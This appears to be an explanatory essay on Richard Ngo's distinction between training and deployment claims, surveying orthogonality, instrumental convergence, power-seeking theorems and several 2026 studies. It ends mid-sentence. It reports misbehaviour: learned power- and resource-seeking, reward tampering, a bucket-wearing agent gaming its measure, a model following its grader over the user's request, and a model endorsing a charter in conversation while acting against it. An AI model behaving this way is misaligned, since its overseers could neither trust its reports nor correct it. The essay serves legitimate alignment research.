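# Richard Ngo's distinction between training claims and deployment claims in the argument for AI risk

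## The classic argument and Ngo's distinction between training and deployment

Much of the worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, goes back to a few philosophical claims by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2021 Richard Ngo published a post called "Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment" on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He argued that these claims describe which minds could exist, while the danger depends on which minds machine learning is likely to produce. Ngo left a research engineering job at DeepMind in September 2020 and joined OpenAI a year later, according to the dates in The Org's *Richard Ngo*. He worked on governance there and is now an independent researcher studying multi-agent intelligence, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*.

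### The classic argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

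The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the goals such machines would have in common. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom held that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that these goals "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples include self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from alteration, and acquiring resources. The sand-counter needs to keep running to continue counting, and it could use more computers to check its count.

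Yudkowsky set out a longer version in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), written for the research institute where he worked. He added that an AI able to improve itself could become extremely intelligent, and that human values are too complicated for a machine to hit on by accident. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligent AI could have almost any final goal, and its intelligence alone would not make it benevolent.
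2. With most of those goals, it would have reason to protect itself and to gather resources.
3. People might interfere with its plans, and the matter they are made of is itself a resource.
4. A goal that nobody chose with great care would almost certainly leave out most of what people value.
5. So a superintelligence would probably do enormous harm unless its builders had solved the problem of giving it the right goals.

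Bostrom's conclusion in 2012 was weaker than the fifth step. He wrote that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share human values or leave human interests alone. Ngo and the argument's defenders later disagreed about whether the premises support the stronger conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Bostrom and Armstrong had already acknowledged the gap that Ngo pointed to. In a footnote, Bostrom explained that orthogonality concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. Armstrong went further in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis. He observed that real AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, and that those methods will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. He thought that, for the people building them, the thesis is mainly a warning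 that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This warning gives no estimate of how likely bad goals are, and making one requires examining the methods used to build the AI.

### A process and its product

Nearly all current AI is built by training neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers give the network an input and score its output with a rule called the objective function. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that should improve the score. After a huge number of repetitions, the engineers stop training and deploy the system, which means they copy the weights onto servers and let people use it.

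Let θ be the network's weights and J(θ) the average score they earn. Each step of training replaces θ with roughly θ + η∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the score rises fastest and η is a small step size. J is part of the rule for changing the weights, not part of the network, which runs on θ alone once training stops. If the finished system has anything worth calling a goal, that goal is somewhere in θ, and it need not match J.

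Suppose engineers train a program to find its way out of mazes, and every training maze has a green door at the exit. A program that heads for exits and a program that heads for green doors will earn identical scores, so the engineers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. They find out when somebody runs the program in a maze where the green door is not at the exit.

Ngo's distinction follows this division. He separated claims about the training processes that produce AGIs from claims about the AGIs themselves, which he called deployment claims. "Training on long, difficult tasks tends to produce systems that seek power" is a training claim. "A system that seeks power will resist shutdown" is a deployment claim. Evidence for one can have no bearing on the other, since the second claim could be true even if no realistic training run ever produces a power-seeking system.

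Ngo defines the distinction by what a claim is about. The names can be misread as referring to when something happens, and Ngo's own phrasing sometimes encourages this. Two commenters who liked the post summarised it that way. But a network halfway through training already has dispositions, so a claim about what it would do with access to the internet is a deployment claim by Ngo's definition, even though nobody has deployed the network.

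### What it means to specify a goal

Ngo first applied the distinction to goal specification. He noted that early writers on AGI tended to picture an agent that chooses its actions by consulting a hand-written objective function. His main example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched through possible sequences of moves, rated the resulting positions with a formula written by its designers, and played the move that scored best. Ngo thought AIXI could be read the same way. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but Armstrong points out that in theory it works with any reward signal it is given.

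In both designs the system uses the objective in every decision, so whoever writes the objective has specified the goal, which is no longer true with machine learning. Ngo's "default picture" of how people would give goals to an AGI had two stages. During training, developers would calculate feedback from a mix of human and automated evaluations, and he expected them to reward the system for following commands in ordinary language. At deployment, they would stop using the objective function and give the system commands instead. The hope is that by then it has "internalised" a motivation to act in ways that people would approve of, and so follows the commands sensibly.

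That hope fails in cases of inner misalignment, where a system's learned goals differ from the objective function used to train it, as with the program that heads for green doors. Researchers contrast this with outer misalignment, where the objective function itself rewards the wrong thing. Inner misalignment is hard even to state if one pictures AI as being like Deep Blue, which has no learned motivation that could differ from its scoring formula. Once the objective function and the trained system are seen as separate, whether they match becomes an obvious question. Ngo admitted in a footnote that he no longer understood why the idea had taken him so long to grasp.

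Ngo also thought it "strictly easier" to train an AI to obey ordinary-language commands in a common-sense way than to build one that human values would motivate directly, as some researchers hoped to do. Obedience leaves people in control after training, because they can give a new command if one turns out badly. Ngo's proposal avoids fixing in advance a final goal such as "make people happy", which Yudkowsky had worried would lead an AI to turn everyone's pleasure centres up to maximum.

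Ngo's argument does not justify the phrase "strictly easier", though. Common-sense obedience requires the system to know what people would object to, and Ngo conceded that it must absorb human values to some extent, though plausibly in "a much less demanding way". He also acknowledged that some critics see continued control as a drawback because they worry about who will have it. He responded by proposing to keep AI safety separate from AI governance as far as possible, and to look for safety techniques that anyone could use.

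In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, separates goal alignment (whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal set before it) from value alignment (whether it can apply high-level principles when its objectives are unclear or its situation is new). He grants that the boundary is blurry, since following an instruction well means inferring the intent behind it. When he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment, because capable systems keep encountering situations unlike anything in their training, where they may not extend what they learned in the way their developers intended. He cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of what they had learned in other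 settings. This is evidence against the idea that obedience is the easy part. It also supports Ngo's more basic point, since the whole difficulty lies in the gap between what developers reward and what the system learns from it.

### How sharp is the line?

A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that training and deployment would stay separate. He cited KataGo, to his knowledge the strongest Go program, which its developers keep training while people use it. He guessed that future agents would probably either learn on the job, as humans do, or keep fixed weights but write notes and consult them, because an agent that cannot learn from new mistakes is at a serious disadvantage. He thought it misleading to imagine a training phase in which nothing of consequence happens, followed by a deployment phase in which the system acts on the world but never changes.

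Ngo agreed that there would be no sharp line and that systems would go on learning throughout deployment. He even considered editing the post to mention it. But he gave three reasons for thinking the distinction was still underrated:

- Several ideas in AI safety, including recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended), predate modern machine learning, and researchers need to understand them in its terms.
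- Most research still measured performance in roughly the environment used for training. Stressing the difference draws attention to what carries over to new settings. It also exposes an awkward problem: for most of training there may be no clear idea of what "good behaviour" would be, which makes it hard to reward.
- Early AGIs will probably become generally intelligent before they start real-world work, with their goals largely settled by then. The extra supervision they get afterwards would be comparatively small.

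The first of these is an argument for using the vocabulary of machine learning, and one could accept it without caring where training ends. The third is the most important and the easiest to imagine being wrong, because it is a forecast.

A later Alignment Forum post, "Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy", extended the objection by arguing that the two terms combine several properties that usually occur together but don't have to.

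| Property | Typical of training | Typical of deployment | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep changing | Often fixed | Developers fine-tune a model that is already in use |
| Mistakes | Cheap and expected | Possibly costly | An expensive robot damages itself while learning |
| Contact with the world | In a sandbox, or nobody relies on the outputs | Direct | WebGPT, an OpenAI model that trained outside a sandbox |
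| Situations the system meets | Often a fixed range | Different, and liable to drift | An improving agent reaches situations it could not reach before |

Ngo expected the exceptions to become more common. Companies might put a model to serious use internally before they finished training it, and a dangerous system could do damage during training. The most important change in a system's circumstances might come before release, in the middle of training, when the system becomes intelligent enough to think of plans it had never considered. Ngo advised people to name the property they mean.

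That is good advice, and it seriously weakens the distinction if the distinction is about timing, but much less if it is between a process and its product. KataGo's developers run a process that changes weights, and at any moment there is a particular network with particular habits of play, so one can make claims about either. Continual learning does affect how long a deployment claim stays true, since a finding about this month's network may not hold for next month's.

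### Learning after release in 2026

We can now check Ngo's third reason against how developers deploy agents. Both of the commenter's guesses have partly come true, but the second describes ordinary practice much better. Most agents built on large language models run with frozen weights because constant retraining is costly and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). The paper's system stores what it learns in an external library of skills. For each task, the agent retrieves a relevant skill, carries it out and then revises the library based on the feedback.

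This can make a large difference to what an agent can do. *Learning on the Job* (2026) kept models' weights frozen but gave them an external memory, which they filled with verdicts on their past attempts and later corrections. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed store. Memory also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

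*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious about the field as a whole. It says that agents still cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and that a growing memory fills with stale or conflicting entries that can make the agents perform worse. Methods for updating weights after release exist, but they are expensive, can erase earlier abilities, and lack a dependable way to undo a bad update.

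So Ngo's forecast has held up reasonably well for weights, but it is harder to judge for memory. *Learning on the Job* measured success at tasks, which is evidence about skill, and an agent can become much more skilled without its goals changing. Those scores don't show whether months of accumulated notes could also change what an agent pursues. The claim that they could would be a training claim in Ngo's sense, or close to one, because it is about what a process tends to instil, even if that process starts only after release and doesn't change the weights.

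## Orthogonality: can intelligence and goals be built separately?

Ngo called Bostrom's orthogonality thesis "a fairly weak claim" because it only covers which minds are logically possible, a limit that Bostrom and Armstrong had both acknowledged. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people confuse this claim with a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship and alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. The post warns that this confusion makes hostile AI look more probable than the arguments justify.

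### Garfinkel's missing premise

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an explanation for how a claim about possibility had come to support a claim about likelihood. According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the page for his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that depended on them.

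According to Ngo, Garfinkel argued that proponents had also assumed that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate processes. They talked about "loading a utility function" into a system that was already intelligent. Garfinkel called this assumption the process orthogonality thesis. It can be false even if Bostrom's thesis is true. Similarly, athletes have nearly every combination of strength and endurance, but training that builds one usually changes the other.

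The assumption matters because it leads to a scenario in which a superintelligent system is finished except for its goal, and one mistake in writing that goal is fatal. If ability and goals develop together, this scenario may never occur.

In Garfinkel's loose sense of "goal", a system has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. Developers (or evolution) produce a system through a long series of changes, such as edits to code, updates to weights or genetic mutations. If process orthogonality were true, one could sort these changes fairly cleanly into those that affect capabilities and those that affect goals. Garfinkel thought that a great many changes affect both, and that no clean line separates "capability genes" from "goal genes".

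Someone raised a good objection to Garfinkel's view, pointing out that DeepMind had used general reinforcement learning methods on many different Atari games, so one method seems to produce ability for any goal. Garfinkel agreed that some research helps with a wide variety of systems, as does faster hardware. But he said that when developers use the method to train a particular agent, its goals and capabilities still develop together. The Atari results show that a training method can be neutral between goals, but not that anyone can take a trained Pong player and give it the goal of winning at chess.

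### Ngo's definition and his examples

Ngo found it unclear what "orthogonal" means for processes, so he defined it by two conditions. First, the development process must involve two subprocesses, possibly running at the same time, one that builds in intelligence and one that builds in goals. Second, each subprocess must be able to vary its own result greatly without much affecting how well the other works.

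Process orthogonality can be expressed with two variables, *a* for the work that builds intelligence and *b* for the work that instils goals. The resulting AI has capability C(a, b) and goals G(a, b). Process orthogonality holds if C depends almost entirely on *a* and G almost entirely on *b*, over a wide range of values for both. Ngo insisted that this is a separate question for each way of building AI, so he considered several.

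Monte Carlo tree search is the clearest example of intelligence and goals being built separately. The algorithm picks moves in a game by playing out many possible continuations and recording how they end. Suppose a program has three legal moves and has tried 100 continuations of each, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

| Move | Wins | Losses | Average score | Average with signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
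| A | 70 | 30 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 80 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

A common version of the algorithm gives its next playout to the move with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the move's average score, N is the total number of playouts so far, n is the number given to that move and c is a constant. The square-root term favors moves that have had few playouts. With N = 300 and n = 100 for each of the three moves, that term is about 0.24c for all of them, so Q decides. Under the original scores, the next playout goes to A. If the signs of the scores are flipped, it goes to C, and the program uses the same search procedure to look for losing moves instead of winning ones.

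AIXI passes for the same reason, since its simulations of possible futures are equally useful for any reward function.

Intelligence and goals are harder to separate in Deep Blue, where they are partly connected. Its designers built in many rules of thumb about chess to guide its search, and Ngo pointed out that they would have to change these before it could pursue a different objective intelligently. Garfinkel suspected that adding a minus sign in the right place would still produce a program that seemed to be trying to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but it might still be pretty capable.

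Ordinary machine learning gives developers little ability to set a system's intelligence and goals separately. They choose an objective function and some data, and the same weight updates produce both. Even if the system learned to pursue the objective exactly, developers who wanted it to be intelligent could choose only among objectives that can produce intelligence. Noughts and crosses, for example, never requires complex cognitive skills, so training a network on it cannot produce a highly intelligent system whose goal is to win at the game. The data also restricts the choice, because a system cannot acquire some goals from data that is too limited.

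Ngo then described two designs that might restore the separation. In one, developers pretrain a network on a huge body of text, which makes it very capable, and then fine-tune it with supervised or reinforcement learning to specify its goals. Companies build today's leading models in roughly this way. Ngo thought it conceivable that capabilities come mainly from pretraining and goals mainly from fine-tuning, which would make process orthogonality mostly true.

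The other design is a planner that works out detailed plans and passes them to a reward model, a second network that scores their outcomes. Developers might be able to train the reward model separately and then connect it to the planner. Ngo doubted that the two would stay separate, because the reward model has to interpret the planner's representations of possible outcomes, which gives developers a strong reason to train them together. His doubt seems somewhat weaker now that models often plan in ordinary language, which another model can read without being trained alongside the planner. But reading the written plan helps only to the extent that it matches what the planner will actually do.

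### Why entanglement need not be reassuring

Ngo didn't think we could relax if process orthogonality fails, even if that removes a premise from the classic argument. Safety would then depend on which goals tend to arise in the most effective ways of developing intelligence, and those goals could be dangerous.

Entanglement between intelligence and goals could make AI safer or more dangerous. It would help if developers could not get a useful system without getting its goals roughly right, because they would then notice their mistakes early. But if the tasks that best build general intelligence also reward gaining power, a system trained on them would come to want power as it became more capable. Developers who wanted a harmless system could not set its goals separately, so they would have to settle for a less capable one.

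A commenter who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that introduced the term "inner alignment", defended a version of the thesis. He agreed that the strong form is wrong, because an agent has to learn some goal that leads to good behaviour in training. But he thought capabilities could easily progress faster than alignment. He pointed to a "2D robustness" plot, which shows how well a system's abilities hold up in new situations on one axis and how well its goals hold up on the other. He said much of the case for expecting inner misalignment would disappear if a system could not do well on one axis and badly on the other.

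Ngo called this a good point and suggested that the thesis is "somewhat true, in a 'spherical cow' sense", a reference to physicists' oversimplified models. Some interventions affect only capabilities or only alignment, but the simplification fails on closer inspection, for instance when one considers the curriculum of tasks an agent would need to become generally intelligent. He added that many other people believed in process orthogonality more than he did.

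The two positions are closer than they sound, because inner misalignment can arise even if a system's abilities and goals can't be varied independently. The argument requires only that training determine the abilities more firmly than the goals, which is a much weaker condition. The green-door program, for example, got both its skill and its goal from one objective, but only the skill affected its scores.

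### Do early goals survive later training?

Ngo left open the empirical questions of how much pretraining shapes a system's final goals and how much fine-tuning improves its capabilities. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about both.

The most controlled evidence on goals comes from very small agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to reach an object in an 8×8 maze, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other move. Each agent was trained on a different object, which had one of three colours and one of four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Finally, they put every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object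 it reached first over 100 attempts per pair.

The agents chose fairly coherently between pairs of unfamiliar objects, even though they had not been trained to make such choices. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, as in chess ratings, and these scores correctly predicted the object chosen more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. After the second stage of training, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

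The mathematical model that Brown and Young propose makes it easy to see why. Give each feature a weight, and let an object's value be the sum of its features' weights. Training on a goal raises the weights of that goal's features until the goal reaches some target value V. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

w_new = w_old + [(V − φ·w_old) / ‖φ‖²] φ,

where φ is a list of ones and zeros marking the goal's features. Start from zero with V = 8 and train on a red cross. Red and cross each get a weight of 4. Now train on a red diamond. It is already worth 4 because it is red, so the shortfall is only 4, which red and diamond split between them. Red rises to 6 and diamond to 2, while cross stays at 4 because nothing has pushed it down. In this simplified case the agent values a red cross at 10 and a red diamond at 8, so it should prefer its old goal to the one it has just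 been trained on.

The fitted version of the model is more complicated because it allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and shape mattered more than colour. The order of the stages explained only a small part of the variation, since a version that ignored order did nearly as well as the full one. The experiments also used small image-processing networks in mazes, with one training run per pipeline and at most two stages. Still, the result counts against any simple assumption that the last stage of training decides the goal.

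Text pretraining is different, because it doesn't reward a model for reaching anything. To test whether it shapes later behaviour, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), varying only the material about AI. Some models got synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. The team then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. These were the rates of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

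| Training text | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same fine-tuning, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. So pretraining affected how the models behaved after fine-tuning, as well as what they were able to do.

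In another respect, these results support process orthogonality. The extra documents changed the models' tendencies a great deal but lowered their average score on seven capability tests by only two to four percentage points. The timing of the documents also made little difference. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the rate of misaligned choices after fine-tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been there throughout. Developers therefore seem able to adjust a model's goals largely separately from its capabilities, though they can do so before fine-tuning begins.

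These results call for caution because choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and the experiment did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. It was also odd that, after fine-tuning, the model with extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one.

Other work disagrees about how well the effects of early training survive later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. But Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a motivation that was very easy to erase. They had models choose which ship to send on a trading run. Before fine-tuning, they trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents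 about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same ship.

When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the charter model's examples (2%) with cases that clearly favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so anyone who relied on asking it would have missed the change.

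These findings are more consistent than they first appear. In the mazes, the second stage of training usually gave the agents no reason to stop valuing their old goal. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data that Tice and colleagues used were mostly about misuse and toxic content, not the power-seeking and deception in their scenarios. Early training seems to matter most when later training doesn't address the same goals or behavior. When it does, Baines and colleagues show that a little later training can be enough to override the earlier training. However, their documents came after ordinary pretraining, so a tendency reinforced throughout pretraining might be harder to remove.

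### Does fine-tuning add ability?

The other half of Ngo's question is still in dispute. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a long-running argument over whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already has. The best-known evidence for the second view is Yue and colleagues' 2025 finding that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions given enough attempts at each problem.

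If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model with p = 2% therefore has about a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 200 tries, even though it does far worse on a single try than a trained model with p = 60%. On this view, the base model already had the ability, and reinforcement learning made it reliable.

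*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues for the first view. Reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacked, even though a model cannot get a reward for a solution it never produces. The model can practise simple steps that it sometimes gets right, then combine them into new chains of reasoning. Small gains on each step compound quickly. With a 60% chance of getting each step right, a chain of 30 steps succeeds about once in 4.5 million tries, but at 95% it succeeds about once in five. One can call this bringing out an existing ability, but it is effectively a new ability for anybody who wants the work done or fears what the system might do.

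So fine-tuning probably does change a model's capabilities, and reinforcement learning can change its goals at the same time. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in place of supervised examples on their trading task, again using cases where following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice of ship. With supervised examples, the charter documents had produced a 34% uplift in charter-following for the model they used. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the uplift was 8%, and models trained with and without the charter documents both came to prefer profit. When the researchers let the charter model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then sent the more profitable ship.

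## Instrumental convergence: which goals does training produce?

If developers can't choose an AI's goals separately from its intelligence, it matters a lot which goals tend to develop along with intelligence. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't settle this because, as Ngo pointed out, it too covers only the goals an AGI could have, not the ones it is likely to get.

Let E be the environment in which developers train an AI, G the final goal it ends up with, and R the event that it seeks resources. Then, roughly,

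P(R | E) = Σ_G P(G | E) × P(R | G).

Bostrom's thesis is that the last factor is high for many goals. But if nine goals out of ten would lead an AI to seek resources, and training nearly always produces the tenth, hardly any AIs will seek resources.

Some people proposed estimating P(G | E) with a simplicity prior, which treats simpler utility functions as more probable. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Ngo objected that nobody writes a utility function into a modern AI. Training adjusts weights, so the likely goals are those that neural networks can easily represent, and researchers knew very little about which goals those are. He suggested starting with the training environment, which developers do choose. In reinforcement learning, an environment responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, so the term covers both the data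 and the objective function.

This led him to the training goal convergence thesis, which is a training claim: "a wide range of environments in which we could train an AGI" would make it pursue certain common goals.

### Two reasons to gather timber

Ngo described two ways training could produce agents that seek power or resources. An agent might learn some other final goal and work out that power or resources would help it achieve that goal, much as in Bostrom's argument. Or training might instil power, resources or survival as final goals, because agents that want these things score better.

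Suppose developers train two agents in a building game and score them by how many houses they finish. There are always more houses to build, so more timber always helps. Agent A wants houses and works out that houses need timber. Agent B also wants houses, but it has come to want timber for its own sake, because wanting timber led it to collect more and finish more houses. The two behave identically during training. Then the developers introduce a level where the houses are made of brick. Agent A ignores the trees, while Agent B keeps chopping them down.

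A's motive is more flexible, since A would go after bricks, money or anything else useful in a new situation, including things it had never met in training. B's motive is narrower but harder to switch off. If the developers ask for only three houses, A has no reason to gather timber for a fourth, but B still wants more timber. So the second route is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by giving it bounded goals, which take limited effort to meet and give it no reason to gain ever more resources.

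The second route also requires no insight from the agent. Ngo thought humans plausibly got similar final goals in much the same way. People want food and safety without first deducing that these help them have descendants.

### What Ngo predicted

Ngo predicted, with three qualifications, that agents trained on a difficult enough objective in rich enough environments will develop final goals of preserving themselves, acquiring resources and knowledge, and gaining power.

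Training environments differ from the real world and may reward different things. Ngo left self-improvement off his list because an agent that can't improve itself during training gains nothing by wanting to. It could still see the value of self-improvement after deployment, by the first route. He thought training would still reward the goals he did list, because an environment rich enough to produce AGI would probably make agents act over long periods, and influence is useful over long periods.

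Optimisers also search locally, by making small changes to what an agent already does. Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that scores it, might require finding the file that holds the scores, getting permission to edit it and then changing the right number. The first two steps earn nothing on their own, so Ngo didn't expect training to instil tampering directly. An agent whose final goal was a high score might think of it, but he wasn't sure that training would instil that goal either. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and very few people have that as a final goal. He left open whether "doing well on the objective function" belongs on the list.

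The third limit concerns feedback from AIs that developers trained earlier. If those AIs just model human feedback, they make that feedback cheaper and don't affect the argument. It would be hard to say what training environments will be like if the AIs gave feedback that no group of people could realistically produce, a possibility Ngo set aside.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Ngo divided Goodhart's law in the same way as instrumental convergence. An agent can reason about how to raise a measure, or training can shape the agent to do well on the measure without the agent planning to drive it to extremes.

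The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts an example of the second kind. Researchers rewarded a simple agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Training reinforced wearing the bucket because it scored well, so the agent didn't need to understand how it was scored.

An agent that did understand the measure, and planned to maximise it, might rip out all the plants so that there were no dry tomatoes. The first agent's failures are mostly tricks it learned in training, where somebody might notice them, but this agent could invent new tricks after deployment and would get better at doing so as it became more intelligent.

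### The argument over the name

Ngo originally called his claim the "training convergence thesis". Alex Turner, who had proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, liked the idea but hoped the name wouldn't stick. He said that many things can converge during training, and that "convergence" might suggest these incentives persist however long training goes on. He was also campaigning to replace "instrumental convergence" with "robust instrumentality". Ngo offered "training goal convergence thesis", which Turner called "way better", partly because the "goal" could be either instrumental or final.

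Ngo didn't accept the term "robust instrumentality", though. He argued that calling life on Earth robust means it would be hard to wipe out, not that it was likely to arise. And Bostrom claimed that specific instrumental goals usually emerge, which is a stronger claim than that agents usually reason instrumentally.

Turner replied that his term was basically right for optimal actions because "optimal actions just are", so the question of how they emerge doesn't come up. He agreed that it didn't suit conjectures about what training tends to induce. His reply matters for more than the name because his theorems are about optimal actions.

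### What the power-seeking theorems show

The main theorem comes from a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues called "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward at s, V*(s) is the most that an agent starting there can earn, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. So "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they turn out to be.

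Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for "most" reward functions. They define "most" by shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and then settle permanently in one of two rooms. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end points in six ways. In four of the six, the 3 is in one of the rooms, so a patient agent does best to keep running. With 99 rooms, this is true of 99% of the arrangements.

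They conjectured from results like this that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". But the theorem assumes an agent that maximises reward perfectly, and it counts arrangements of rewards regardless of whether training would produce them. A commenter on Ngo's post, who was otherwise fairly sympathetic to the classic arguments, granted that optimal agents "may not look much at all like trained agents".

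Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close this gap in a 2023 paper, "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents". They assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Many goals fit those rewards but favor different behavior in situations the agent hasn't met. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. Their result is much closer to a training claim, but it still treats training as about equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. Ngo's original worry was that we don't know which goals are easy for networks to learn.

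Thorstad thinks the theorems show much less than people want them to. He points out that Bostrom's thesis makes two claims, that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will therefore pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first if agents care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. An argument for catastrophe also requires agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results of Turner and of Krakovna and Kramár concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much weaker.

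His 2026 paper challenges the use of state counts to predict an agent's behaviour. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. In the example above, with 100 dream states and two rooms, dreaming would be the best choice in about 98% of arrangements. So either we can make most AIs safe by giving them access to Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

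Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the shuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a criminal, but luck isn't what kept him from being one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to be one. He notes that Turner's model includes neither value learning nor training environments, which is essentially Ngo's point, although Thorstad is much more sceptical of the conclusion.

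Thorstad's optimism also depends on claims about training. He thinks a superintelligent AI would need far less than perfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows the model could predict what people would object to. But the ship-dispatching model that Baines and colleagues studied kept endorsing its egalitarian charter in conversation while choosing the profitable ship, so an acceptable answer is weak evidence about what a model will do.

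### Does training teach models to seek reward?

We now have some direct evidence on the question that Ngo left open. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. When asked for a random odd number, one copy from late in the run noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

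Anecdotes like this don't measure how common the tendency is, and models are often suspicious of claims in their prompts. So the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) while users, say, prefer ordinary loops. Another copy read the reverse. The measure is

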